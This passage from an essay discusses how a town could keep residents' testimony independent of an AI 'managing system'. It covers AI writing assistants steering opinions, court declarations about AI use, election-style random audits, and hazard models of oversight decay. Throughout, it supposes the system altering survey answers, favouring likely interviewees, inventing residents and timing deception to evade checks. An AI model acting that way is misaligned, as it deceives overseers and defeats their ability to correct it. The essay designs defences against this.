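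A different kind of assistant affects what people think of saying. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied software that offers to finish a writer's sentence whenever she pauses for about two seconds. They interviewed 19 people who had just used it to write about whether social media is good for society, and replayed each person's session to help them recall their thoughts. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. In both studies, the researchers had set up the assistant to favour or oppose social media.

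Participants said that when a suggestion appeared while they were planning a sentence, they stopped working out what they thought and started deciding whether they agreed with it. One man had meant to write mostly about the benefits, but the assistant kept suggesting fake news, harassment and mental health, and he accepted these because they "weren't wrong". Another participant disliked the assistant's optimistic suggestions and argued against them, so they still determined what she wrote about. Most felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything, though they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

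The larger set of records fits these accounts. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the hostile one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished in only about 7.5 percent less time, partly because they spent so long reading suggestions. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an old model, and its bias was stronger than most products would show openly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other assistants. Bhat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which opinionated assistants changed what people said they believed afterwards.

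In Ruth's town, the app can change what she reports just by suggesting "My deliveries have been" whenever she pauses. She has plenty of true things to say about deliveries, and she runs out of time before she gets to the clinic. If she has spent a month talking with the same app about parcels, she may still leave the clinic out of her final letter even with the suggestions turned off.

### What a witness would have to declare

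In England and Wales, a witness in a civil trial usually gives a written statement, which is supposed to be in her own words and not the product of leading questions. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on how the civil courts should work, suggested requiring a declaration that AI had not generated the content of these statements. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation On Use Of AI* (2026), the council found it difficult to see how AI drafting could comply with the existing rules. Transcription and spell-checking would not have needed a declaration.

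The final report, which Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates to 29 October, goes further and recommends that witnesses of fact declare that any AI used in preparing their statement "has not generated or influenced its substantive content". The committee that writes the civil courts' rules still has to decide whether to adopt this recommendation.

Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the definitions of "generate" and "influence". AI generates content if it produces or modifies it, even unintentionally, as when a model rewrites Ruth's paragraph. It influences content if it affects the "selection, analysis, development or evaluation" of that content without producing any of it, as when an assistant suggests deliveries that she then describes entirely in her own words. SCL, an association for technology lawyers, gives the example of an employee who has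 AI turn his notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The AI may stress some events over others or make one seem to have caused another, and the employee can't fix this just by checking the text for mistakes.

The second verb is much harder to apply. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, warns that it could cover sensible uses such as putting raw evidence into chronological order. A chronology matters for testimony because it can suggest causes. If an AI system lists Ruth's missed appointment in January before her nine-week wait, a reader may conclude that she brought the wait on herself.

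The Civil Justice Council compares such uses of AI to witness coaching, which English law forbids. The comparison comes from R v FGD, a criminal case decided by the Court of Appeal in 2026, in which a chatbot had coached a witness. The court warned that nobody may coach a witness on the substance of their evidence by any means, including AI, and that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare. A fair trial was still possible, partly because there was an earlier account.

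An earlier account gives the court something to compare with the later evidence. If the witness described a blue car before talking to the chatbot and a red one afterwards, a lawyer can ask her why. The comparison is less useful if an AI interviewer took the earlier account, as in the robbery experiment, because that account may already contain the tattoo. In Ruth's town, the council could keep a box at the post office for sealed, dated notes that residents write by hand when something goes wrong. It would open a resident's envelope only if she later testifies.

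The declaration's wording covers AI used in preparing the statement, so Ruth can truthfully sign it if she writes hers without AI help, even though she has read the managing system's news every morning for years. If the court read it more widely, as a declaration that AI had never affected what a witness remembers or thinks, nobody in her town could sign. Tom's case falls between these two readings. On the evening the clinic turned him away, months before anyone asked him for a statement, he talked about it with his AI assistant, which told him which parts of his story mattered. He wasn't preparing a statement then, but the conversation may have affected his evidence more than a spell-checker would.

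Cases like Tom's will be common. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, said in February 2026 that almost everyone who goes to court without a lawyer now uses AI. Prince quotes him in *AI and the evolving risks to justice* as saying that people used to turn first to a lawyer and now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot. The declaration would also apply to these people, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026).

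Witnesses are poor judges of whether AI influenced them, so even a careful, honest one could be wrong when signing a statement about it. Nearly everyone in the picture game didn't notice the chatbot's effect on their vocabulary, and people who wrote with the opinionated assistant felt in full control. Witnesses should be better at reporting how they used AI. Ruth can reliably write, "On 3 May I asked the app how to word a complaint about the clinic, and I used its second paragraph." The Civil Justice Council doesn't want witnesses of fact to list their tools in this way, but it does want expert witnesses to disclose any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, with enough detail for the other side to test it.

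The rule for experts would suit Ruth's council better. If the council accepted only residents who could deny all influence, it would hear mainly from people who avoid the managing system, many of them probably because they dislike it. If it let everyone testify and asked what AI help they had used, it could compare people who had help with people who hadn't.

Disclosures of AI use can also be false or incomplete. In Cornwall Council v M, a family case from 2026, an expert said she had used AI only as an administrative tool and had checked everything. Her report still contained the AI's remarks to her about why the new version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The judge gave her evidence little weight, for this and other reasons. Such evidence will usually be missing, because most people who understate their use of AI will delete remarks like these.

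### Influence before AI

People have always been able to influence witnesses without chatbots. In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the chatbot experiment, and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on whether the question said "hit", "bumped" or "collided". Chan and colleagues also review experiments in which researchers tried to persuade adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. About 25 percent reported such a memory in the original study and 35 percent in a larger replication.

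The Civil Justice Council's working group made a similar point about the law in June, when it recognised that many worries about AI overlap with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Civil Justice Council Publishes Update On Consultation Responses Regarding Use Of AI*, 2026). A friend who goes over Ruth's story with her may tidy it up as much as an app would. AI quite possibly adds little to the total influence on a typical witness, and replaces some of what used to come from relatives, newspapers and colleagues.

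The amount of influence matters less to a council than whether the influences point the same way. Suppose that outside influence changes the answers of 100 residents out of 1,000. If it comes from relatives and neighbours, and each is as likely to push an answer up as down, most of the changes cancel out. The favourable total will typically be off by about 10 residents, because the spread of 100 random pushes is the square root of 100. If one managing system changes the same number of answers, always in its own favour, the total is off by 100, even though the individual witnesses are no more suggestible.

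Yakura and colleagues describe AI as a hub with many spokes, closer to early broadcasting than to conversation among equals. Having several AI companies may not help much. Röttger and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and all three changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure.

Concentrated influence also existed long before computers, in towns with one newspaper, one church and one employer, and a state broadcaster can reach a whole country. The managing system adds the ability to speak to each resident separately, with a different message for Ruth than for Tom, so they can't easily compare notes to find out what it has been telling people.

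English courts have never expected witnesses to be free of outside influence. They let a witness read newspapers and talk to her husband, but they don't let anyone coach her on the substance of her evidence. The council could likewise accept that many things shape residents' opinions and concentrate on one influence, the system that the testimony is about. If that system ran the clinic but not the parks, residents could use any help they liked with a letter about the parks, including the system's, but they couldn't use the system's help with a letter about the clinic.

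Such a rule doesn't undo the system's influence in the years before the letter. The council can estimate that influence on the town as a whole, though not on Ruth, by controlling what some residents read. It could choose half the streets at random and send them a newspaper written by people for three months, while the other half keep the system's news. If 70 percent of residents who kept the system's news then call life good, compared with 60 percent of those who got the newspaper, the system's news probably raises the figure by about 10 percentage points, provided enough streets take part and the human editors don't slant their coverage. The true effect is likely to be larger, because neighbours talk across streets and three months of a different newspaper won't undo what people have absorbed over ten years.

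## Checking AI-carried testimony with a small independent sample

Ruth's council can't afford to collect handwritten letters or send clerks to interview all 10,000 residents every year. It could instead let the managing system collect most of the testimony through the town's app, then have clerks interview a few hundred randomly chosen residents in person. If the answers from this check sample match what the app delivered, the council has some reason to believe the rest.

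Nobody seems to have tried this with an AI system that runs a town, but election offices do something similar when they count paper ballots by machine and then have people examine a random selection by hand. In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind, on a Senate race with about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Sixteen other states conduct similar audits, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026).

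### How an election audit decides when to stop

In a risk-limiting audit, auditors keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won, and if they never get it, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the announced winner lost.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an audit with a 10 percent risk limit that needs only pencil and paper. If the machines report that a candidate won 60 percent of the vote, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot for her and by 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else. If the score passes 9.9, they accept the result. If it drops below 0.011, they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count.

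Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that vote if the winner has 59 percent support, divided by its probability if the race is tied. It is 1.18 for a vote for her (0.59 ÷ 0.5) and 0.82 for a vote against her (0.41 ÷ 0.5). The audit uses 59 percent instead of 60 to allow for small errors in the count. It takes about 120 ballots on average if her true share is 60 percent, 480 if it is 55 percent and 3,860 if it is 52 percent. The number of people who voted hardly affects how many ballots the audit needs. Lindeman and Stark calculate that roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

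The council would usually need to know more than whether most residents are content. If the app reports that 70 percent of residents call life good, the council might want to rule out a true share of 60 percent or less. It can multiply the score by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, for each favourable interview, and by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for each unfavourable one. If the true share is 70 percent, the score will pass 9.9 after about 110 interviews on average. If it is 60 percent or lower, the score has at most about a 10 percent chance of ever passing 9.9. Clerks would probably work in rounds and calculate the score each evening. Election auditors also draw many ballots at a time, and Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) designed stopping rules for such rounds because the usual rule, meant for single draws, wastes effort.

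Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the machine kept a record of how it read each one, because they can compare the record with the paper. For a 52 to 48 percent result, Lindeman and Stark's formula requires 120 ballots instead of 3,860, as long as they all match. Merced County in California used this method in 2011 for a mayoral race with a margin of under 3 percent. The county's machines couldn't report how they read individual ballots, so a graduate student wrote software that read images of all 7,120. The software found the same winner, and its readings matched all 198 paper ballots that the auditors checked.

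### How many residents to check

If the managing system has altered a fraction f of the stored answers and clerks check m of them at random, the chance that they find at least one altered answer is

$$1 - (1 - f)^m.$$

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered answer, clerks need to check 59 randomly chosen answers if the system altered 5 percent of them, and 299 if it altered 1 percent. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction altered, and it is nearly the same for a town as for a country. Altering 1 percent of the answers can move the favourable share by at most one percentage point, so a few hundred checks should detect any alteration large enough to change the overall result much. This assumes that a clerk can always tell an altered answer from a genuine one.

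The council can also use the interviews to estimate the favourable share directly. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 interviews. Thirty interviewers who each complete four interviews a day would finish in nine working days. A country of ten million would need no more interviews for the same margin, though the interviewers would travel more.

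A random sample of 1,000 people can be much more accurate than a very large survey of whoever happens to answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was overestimating the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points by May 2021. In India, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was about as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. A smaller, designed survey of about 2,700 people did better, but was still only about as accurate as a random sample of 9.

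Even the smaller Indian survey was therefore far less accurate than its size suggests, and the council's could be too if many residents refuse to answer. If 300 of the 1,000 people drawn refuse and 60 percent of the other 700 say life is good, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent. The clerks' time is probably better spent going back to the residents who didn't open the door than adding new names.

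The council would still need the app for detail. Dividing 1,000 interviews among 20 districts gives 50 per district, with a margin of error of about 14 points in each. The app can collect testimony from everyone by the river, and the council can use the independent sample to check whether the app's reports are reliable.

### Keeping the draw secret until the visit

If the managing system knows which answers clerks will check, it can alter the others. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, therefore says that election officials should publish the machine's records before anyone generates the random numbers. For a June 2026 runoff, Georgia's officials posted a fingerprint of the machine-tally file on social media, which let anyone later confirm that the file hadn't changed, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit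 Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). In Ruth's town, before anyone rolled the dice, the system would have to hand over every stored answer and the clerk would write their fingerprint on paper.

Many election offices use dice. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes how twenty people in Georgia each rolled a ten-sided die in May 2026 to produce a 20-digit number. Lindeman and Stark recommend involving several parties, because one honest participant can spoil an attempt to rig the result. If several residents each roll a die and the clerk keeps only the last digit of the sum, that digit is random as long as at least one die is fair and nobody chooses a number after seeing that die's roll. The managing system may have made some of the dice, so residents should bring old ones from home.

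Election offices then feed the long number into software that generates the whole list of ballots to check. Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Random Seed* notes that observers can reproduce the list. Ruth's council may not have a computer it trusts, but it can roll dice for each record separately. Four digits are enough to pick one of 10,000 records, so a sample of 300 takes 1,200 digits, which a few people can roll in a tedious evening without any software.

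Unlike election officials, the council should keep the result of its draw secret until the interviews are over. *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026) describes officials rolling dice on a livestream, which does no harm if the ballots are locked away. But if the council livestreams Ruth's name, the managing system can offer her a clinic appointment that afternoon. The council should hold the draw in a room without devices, in front of a few residents, and send the clerks out immediately. It can publish the rolls after the last interview. Residents who weren't in the room will have to trust those who were, which is a real disadvantage compared with an election.

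### People who aren't on the register

Election auditors need a list of where all the ballots are. Rivest warns against taking this list from the machines being audited, because a malicious scanner could leave ballots out. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that even an accidental error in the list can invalidate an ordinary audit if it is about as large as the winning margin. The council's equivalent of this list is the residents' register, which the managing system keeps.

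Clerks can avoid the register by sampling places instead of names. They divide an old paper map into small areas, choose some by dice, and walk through each chosen area writing down every dwelling. They roll again to choose dwellings, and once more to choose an adult in each. Someone who lives with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be chosen as someone who lives alone, so her answer counts four times as much.

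The US Census Bureau checks its own work in much the same way. Its *2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Independent Listing Operational Assessment Report* describes how field staff listed every housing unit in the sampled areas without using any earlier address information. The Bureau then interviewed people there and looked for each of them in the census. It found that the census had counted too few people in six states and too many in eight.

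Clerks can also use the matching to estimate how many people the register omits. If they find 500 residents and 450 of them are on the register, the register covers about 90 percent of the town. If 9,000 of its entries are real people, the town has about 10,000 residents. This estimate works only if people missing from the register are as easy for clerks to find as everyone else. Residents who hide from both will make the register look more complete than it is. The Bureau's survey also left out people in group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes, so clerks in Ruth's town would have to sample them separately.

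Sampling by area is less precise because neighbours tend to have similar experiences. With ten interviews in each area and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, 1,000 interviews are only as precise as about 690 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

Fuller and colleagues suggest a faster way to test a list. Auditors get a rough count they can trust, for example by weighing stacks of ballots, and compare it with the machine's exact figures. They then hand-count a few random batches. In the researchers' model of a California election with a 3 percent margin, this makes one kind of audit about 438 times faster, because most of the time would otherwise go to counting every batch. The council could similarly count the occupied flats in a few dozen random streets. If the counts agree with the register, it could use the register for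 the rest of the town.

The council also has to look for invented residents in the file, and a clerk who starts by knocking on doors will never find one. Fuller and colleagues describe the same problem in audits that pick a paper ballot and then look up its record, since these audits never reach a record that has no ballot. But a clerk who starts from stored answers will never find residents whose answers are missing. The council should therefore divide the sample, with some clerks taking a stored answer and looking for the person who gave it, and others knocking on a door and looking for that resident's answer in the file.

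### Asking Ruth twice

Unlike a marked ballot, Ruth's answer may change between Monday and Friday. If one resident in ten gives a different rating the second time, half of them better and half worse, the clerk will find about three stored answers that are too favourable and three that are too unfavourable in 59 interviews, even if nobody has tampered with them. If the managing system has also made 5 percent of the answers more favourable, she will find about six and three, which could easily be chance. In 300 interviews she would find about 30 and 15. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided in the system's favour only about 2 percent of the time. Ordinary changes of mind therefore raise the number of checks needed from 59 to about 300.

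Residents might also answer an app differently from a person, and all in the same direction. If they are afraid of the managing system, their stored answers will look too favourable even though the system altered nothing. To distinguish this from tampering, the clerk can ask Ruth for a fresh answer and then show her the stored one. If she says, "I never wrote that," the council has evidence of tampering. If she says, "I wrote it, but I was being careful," the record is accurate but the council still can't rely on the app.

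The clerk mustn't see the stored answer before writing down Ruth's new one. Rivest thinks election auditors who know what the machine recorded would be too tempted to read an unclear ballot the same way, though he sees no harm in showing them the record after they have written down their own reading. The clerk could carry the stored answer in a sealed envelope and open it with Ruth at the end of the interview. She should ask the questions in the app's words and include some about facts, such as when Ruth first requested a doctor, because those answers should change less than Ruth's opinion of the town.

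### Who counts, and who pays them

People make mistakes when they count. Wyoming required its counties to hand-count 5 percent of the ballots in certain races in 2026 and compare the results with the machines'. Campbell County found 10 discrepancies and attributed all of them to human counting errors, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Estimates of the cost ranged from about $70 in one county to $500 in others.

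Software can check more records than people can. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reported that an audit by the company Enhanced Voting covered all 4.2 million ballots in Georgia's November 2026 election and found discrepancies in 204 ballot images. But a council that used an AI system to compare the interviews with the stored answers would be relying on a machine again. Two people can instead read 300 interviews separately, tally them in pencil and discuss the ones they classified differently.

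The clerks also need protection from the managing system. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck a random sample of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

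If the managing system pays the clerk's wages, she is in much the same position as the auditors the factories paid. The council should pay her from a fund the system doesn't control, assign her streets by lot, and send a second clerk to some of the same homes. The Gujarat result also suggests that honest checks could improve both the survey and life in the town, if someone has the power to act on them.

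### What a matching sample can miss

If the managing system's news has persuaded everyone that nine weeks is a short wait, people will give the clerks and the app the same answer, so the check will not reveal any problem.

The system could also give better treatment to the people clerks are likely to interview. Drawing residents at random from the whole town makes this pointless, because with 300 interviews among 10,000 residents, each person has only a 3 percent chance of selection. Sampling by area makes the selection easier to predict. If the system sees clerks listing doors in 30 of the town's 300 streets, it can work out that people living there have about a 30 percent chance of being interviewed. The clerks should therefore interview people on the day they list the doors, or ask mainly about the previous year, which the system can no longer change.

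A small random sample can also miss rare harms. If 20 residents report serious injuries at the clinic and the system alters only their answers, 300 random checks have a 45 percent chance of finding even one altered answer. The clerks can add people they have reason to worry about, such as recent patients, but they have to leave these people out of the percentages because they didn't choose them at random.

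### When the answers don't match

Officials tend to have innocent explanations for discrepancies. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* found seven discrepancies in 55 batches of ballots and says such differences typically come from counting mistakes or unclear marks. That is very likely true, but an AI system running the infrastructure could just as plausibly blame a discrepancy in testimony on Ruth's memory or the clerk's hearing.

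Lindeman and Stark's rule avoids that argument, because a discrepancy leads to more checking whatever its cause. With a 10 percent margin, auditors need to check 48 ballots if everything matches. Each vote that the machine credited to the winner but people read as a vote for a loser adds 70 ballots. The council could decide in advance that every stored answer a resident disowns adds 50 interviews. A forgetful resident would then take up some of the clerks' time, but nobody could dismiss her objection.

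If the mismatch persists, someone has to act on it. An election audit can end in a full hand count that replaces the result, but *SOBA* noted in 2011 that American audit laws generally had no provision for correcting a wrong outcome. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) states that the Bureau had "no intent to adjust the census counts" and would use the findings to improve later censuses. Cris Feldman, a Texas election lawyer quoted by Houston Public Media, thought that whether officeholders would respect the audit mattered more than what it found.

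Unlike election officials, Ruth's council can discard the app's figure and use the one from the check sample, since an estimate within 3 or 4 points is good enough for many decisions. It could also pay for a full round of human interviews or take the survey away from the managing system. The council needs to have these powers in place before the first check, with named people who can use them without the system's help.

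If the system drafts the budget and controls the town's payments, councillors might learn that 60 percent of residents are content, not the 70 percent the system reported, and be unable to do anything about the clinic. They could still read the figure aloud in the square, and residents could decide how far to trust the system in matters they still control. But once the system has failed a check without consequences, it has little reason to pass the next one.

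## How long independence could last

Even if this year's check sample matches the app's results and the council has the power to act if next year's doesn't, the council still has to decide whether to train clerks and buy paper for the long term. If the four-premise argument is right, every channel fails eventually, but the premises don't imply when. A channel that stays independent for thirty years is worth building with care, but one that lasts eighteen months may fail before its clerks have learned the job.

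A channel can stop carrying independent testimony in three ways. The managing system can compromise it, so that readers no longer learn what people said. The people and supplies it needs can disappear without any attack, as they did when Denmark's national letter service ended. Or the channel can keep working until the last witnesses whose judgment formed outside the system's influence have died. No single estimate covers all three, because the first depends on the system's abilities, the second on the town's budget and the third on how long people live.

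### Better locks can buy decades or months

The hazard rate is the chance per month that the managing system compromises a channel that is still intact. Nobody has measured it for any testimony channel, so the model below only illustrates how much the duration of independence depends on whether the hazard rate grows.

If the monthly hazard of losing independence stays at h, the channel has an even chance of staying independent for at least (ln 2)/h months. With h = 0.001, or about 1 chance in 1,000 each month, that is 693 months, or about 58 years.

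Now suppose the hazard starts at h and doubles every D months because the system keeps getting more capable. After t months it has reached h × 2^(t/D). Adding up the hazard over those months gives the chance that the channel is still intact:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{hD}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/D} - 1\right)\right)$$

Setting this to one half and solving for t gives the median survival:

$$t_{1/2} = D \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(\ln 2)^2}{hD}\right)$$

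Actuaries use the same kind of curve for adult death rates, which also rise roughly exponentially.

| Monthly hazard at the start | Hazard stays constant | Doubles every 20 months | Doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 years | 35 months | 17 months |
| 0.001 | 58 years | 93 months | 33 months |
| 0.0001 | 578 years | 158 months | 50 months |

If the hazard is constant, cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 gives the council 52 more years of independence. If the hazard doubles every five months, the same cut adds only 16 months, because a little over three doublings cancel a tenfold reduction. The system could catch up before the next election even if the council spent heavily on better safeguards.

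A channel with several steps tends to fail at the step whose hazard grows fastest, even if that step looked safest at first. Suppose people carry and store Ruth's letter at a constant hazard of 0.001 per month, and someone then types the totals into a computer. The computer's hazard starts at 0.0001 per month and doubles every five months. Adding the computer shortens the channel's median time to failure from 58 years to about four.

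The model also assumes that compromises arrive at random, while a deceiving system would choose when to act. It might leave a channel alone for years and then falsify the one survey that decides whether the town keeps the system. The hazard may also rise suddenly, since a lock may work perfectly until the day the system learns to open it. And the council won't see a compromise when it happens. If it runs a check sample once a year, and the check always catches tampering, it will have relied on a bad channel for six months on average before finding out.

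### What doubles every few months

Among the growing hazards, attacks on computers are the best measured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models hacking tasks, rates each task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task the models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

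If the hazard doubled at the same pace and started at 0.001, that revision would cut the median survival from 47 months to 31. A council that had relied on the November figure would have lost a third of its planned time in three months, even though its computers had not been changed.

But a model that can handle longer tasks isn't always more likely to break in. If an expert could find a weakness in the council's computer in ten minutes, a model that can handle twelve-hour tasks is hardly more dangerous to it than one that can handle an hour. If the only way in would take an expert a month, neither model may get in. In AISI's tests on two simulated company networks, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. Those networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access. AISI says its results don't show how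 well the models would do against defended, real-world systems. On the other hand, it limited how much computation the models could use on the main tasks, so the figures for those tasks understate what the models can do.

None of this carries over to a sealed envelope, because AISI's tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and an envelope has no software. The managing system would still have to reach and replace each letter separately, and better hacking wouldn't give it faster robots or more of them in the room. Better hacking may help with related tasks, such as learning from the clinic's files which letters are worth replacing. General progress in AI could also make forgeries more convincing or help the system persuade a keyholder to lend her key.

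AI's physical skills are also improving, though apparently more slowly. The research non-profit METR compared the pace of AI progress in different kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 2 to 6 months in software, mathematics and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR describes the data as noisy, and driving is at best a loose guide to how soon robots will open envelopes neatly. But METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, so the council shouldn't assume that physical hazards will stay constant forever.

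### Paper, isolated devices and private talk

The hazard is closest to constant for paper that people carry and store. It depends on how many robots are in town, which doors they can open and how long they need for each letter. The council controls most of these factors, so a purchase could raise the hazard more than a new AI model would. If the council buys cleaning robots that work in the archive at night, the hazard might rise tenfold in a week.

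An isolated device is different because most of the risk comes when the council buys it and each time someone repairs it. If every repair carries a 1 percent chance of introducing a corrupt part, the device has an even chance of surviving 69 repairs, or 69 years for a recorder that needs one repair a year. But the system may get better at hiding things in parts, so the tenth repair could be riskier than the first. Hardware made before capable AI avoids this problem only if its spare parts are equally old. And if the clerk plugs the memory card into a networked computer, the recording faces the fast-growing hazard from then on.

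For most of history, listening to everyone was too expensive, which protected ordinary private conversations even in places full of informers. A managing system could transcribe every conversation near a microphone, so that protection now depends on where the microphones are. The risk of being overheard grows as the town installs more devices, though Ruth and Tom can reduce it by walking into a field. If the system does overhear them, it compromises only that conversation. However, a private conversation reaches few people, and the council can't count it.

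Hand-carried paper and private talk could plausibly stay uncompromised for decades longer than a networked survey. They are more likely to end because people stop using them.

### Losing the people who run the channel

Suppose the council votes each year on whether to pay for the clerks, with a 10 percent chance each time that it votes no. The paper channel then has about an even chance of lasting less than seven years, however good the seals are. Reducing the yearly risk of a no vote to 5 percent would double the channel's expected life, which is more than most locks could do.

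Supplies are easier to maintain than a staff of skilled clerks. If residents write 1,000 letters a year and each takes three sheets, including the copy, fifty years of letters need 150,000 sheets, or 300 reams, which would fit in a small storeroom. Spare parts and blank tapes for tape recorders are harder to keep that long. The council also needs clerks who know how to draw a sample with dice, ask an open question and read bad handwriting, and it can't stockpile those skills.

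Such skills fade without use. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people had learned a skill and then stopped using it. The loss was close to zero right after training and grew to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. If scores are normally distributed, the average person after a year off would do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training. Mental skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. Interviewing depends on accurate mental work, so it may fade quickly too. The paper also describes evidence that spatial memory declined over three years in people who used satellite navigation. It declined more in heavier users, although those users hadn't started with a poorer sense of direction. A clerk who is supposed to find her way with a paper map may have the same trouble.

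The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to spot growths in the bowel. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas,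 the more dangerous kind, that they found hardly changed.

The study didn't randomly choose which doctors got the software, so something else may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubted that such experienced people could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

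A later Norwegian trial supports the idea of changed habits. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Their trial isn't conclusive, because it used a less established measure and some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

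*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further study, not as an established effect. There is even less evidence for other kinds of work. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) found no study that measured the same people's attention or writing ability over several years of AI use.

Ruth's council would recover more easily if its clerks had lost a habit than if they had lost a skill. A clerk who has got used to the app may miss things on her first day back with a notebook and be fine by the end of the month. But if the last person who drew samples by dice retired ten years ago, nobody is left to show her how. The Romanian hospitals that returned to paper after a ransomware attack still had staff who remembered the old methods, but a hospital that loses its network in 2045 may not have any.

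### Overseers who stop looking

People can also keep their jobs and gradually lose the ability to do them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI wears down the abilities it requires. People approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, and then they get less practice at the careful checking they would need when something goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, because as a machine improves, its operator becomes less prepared to take over.

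Mitchell and colleagues add that people's approval can affect how the AI is trained. If developers treat a tired person's quick approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. The same could happen in Ruth's town, without anyone intending it, if councillors rate the managing system's summaries by how easy they are to read.

That position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of their evidence comes from short experiments or users' self-reports. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) follows people through three rounds of questions. The share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19 to 65 percent, but by the last round, confidence in checking AI's answers to complex problems was only 59 percent. The paper presents its results as a loss of skill, but confidence isn't the same as ability,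 and people may have become more realistic about what they can check.

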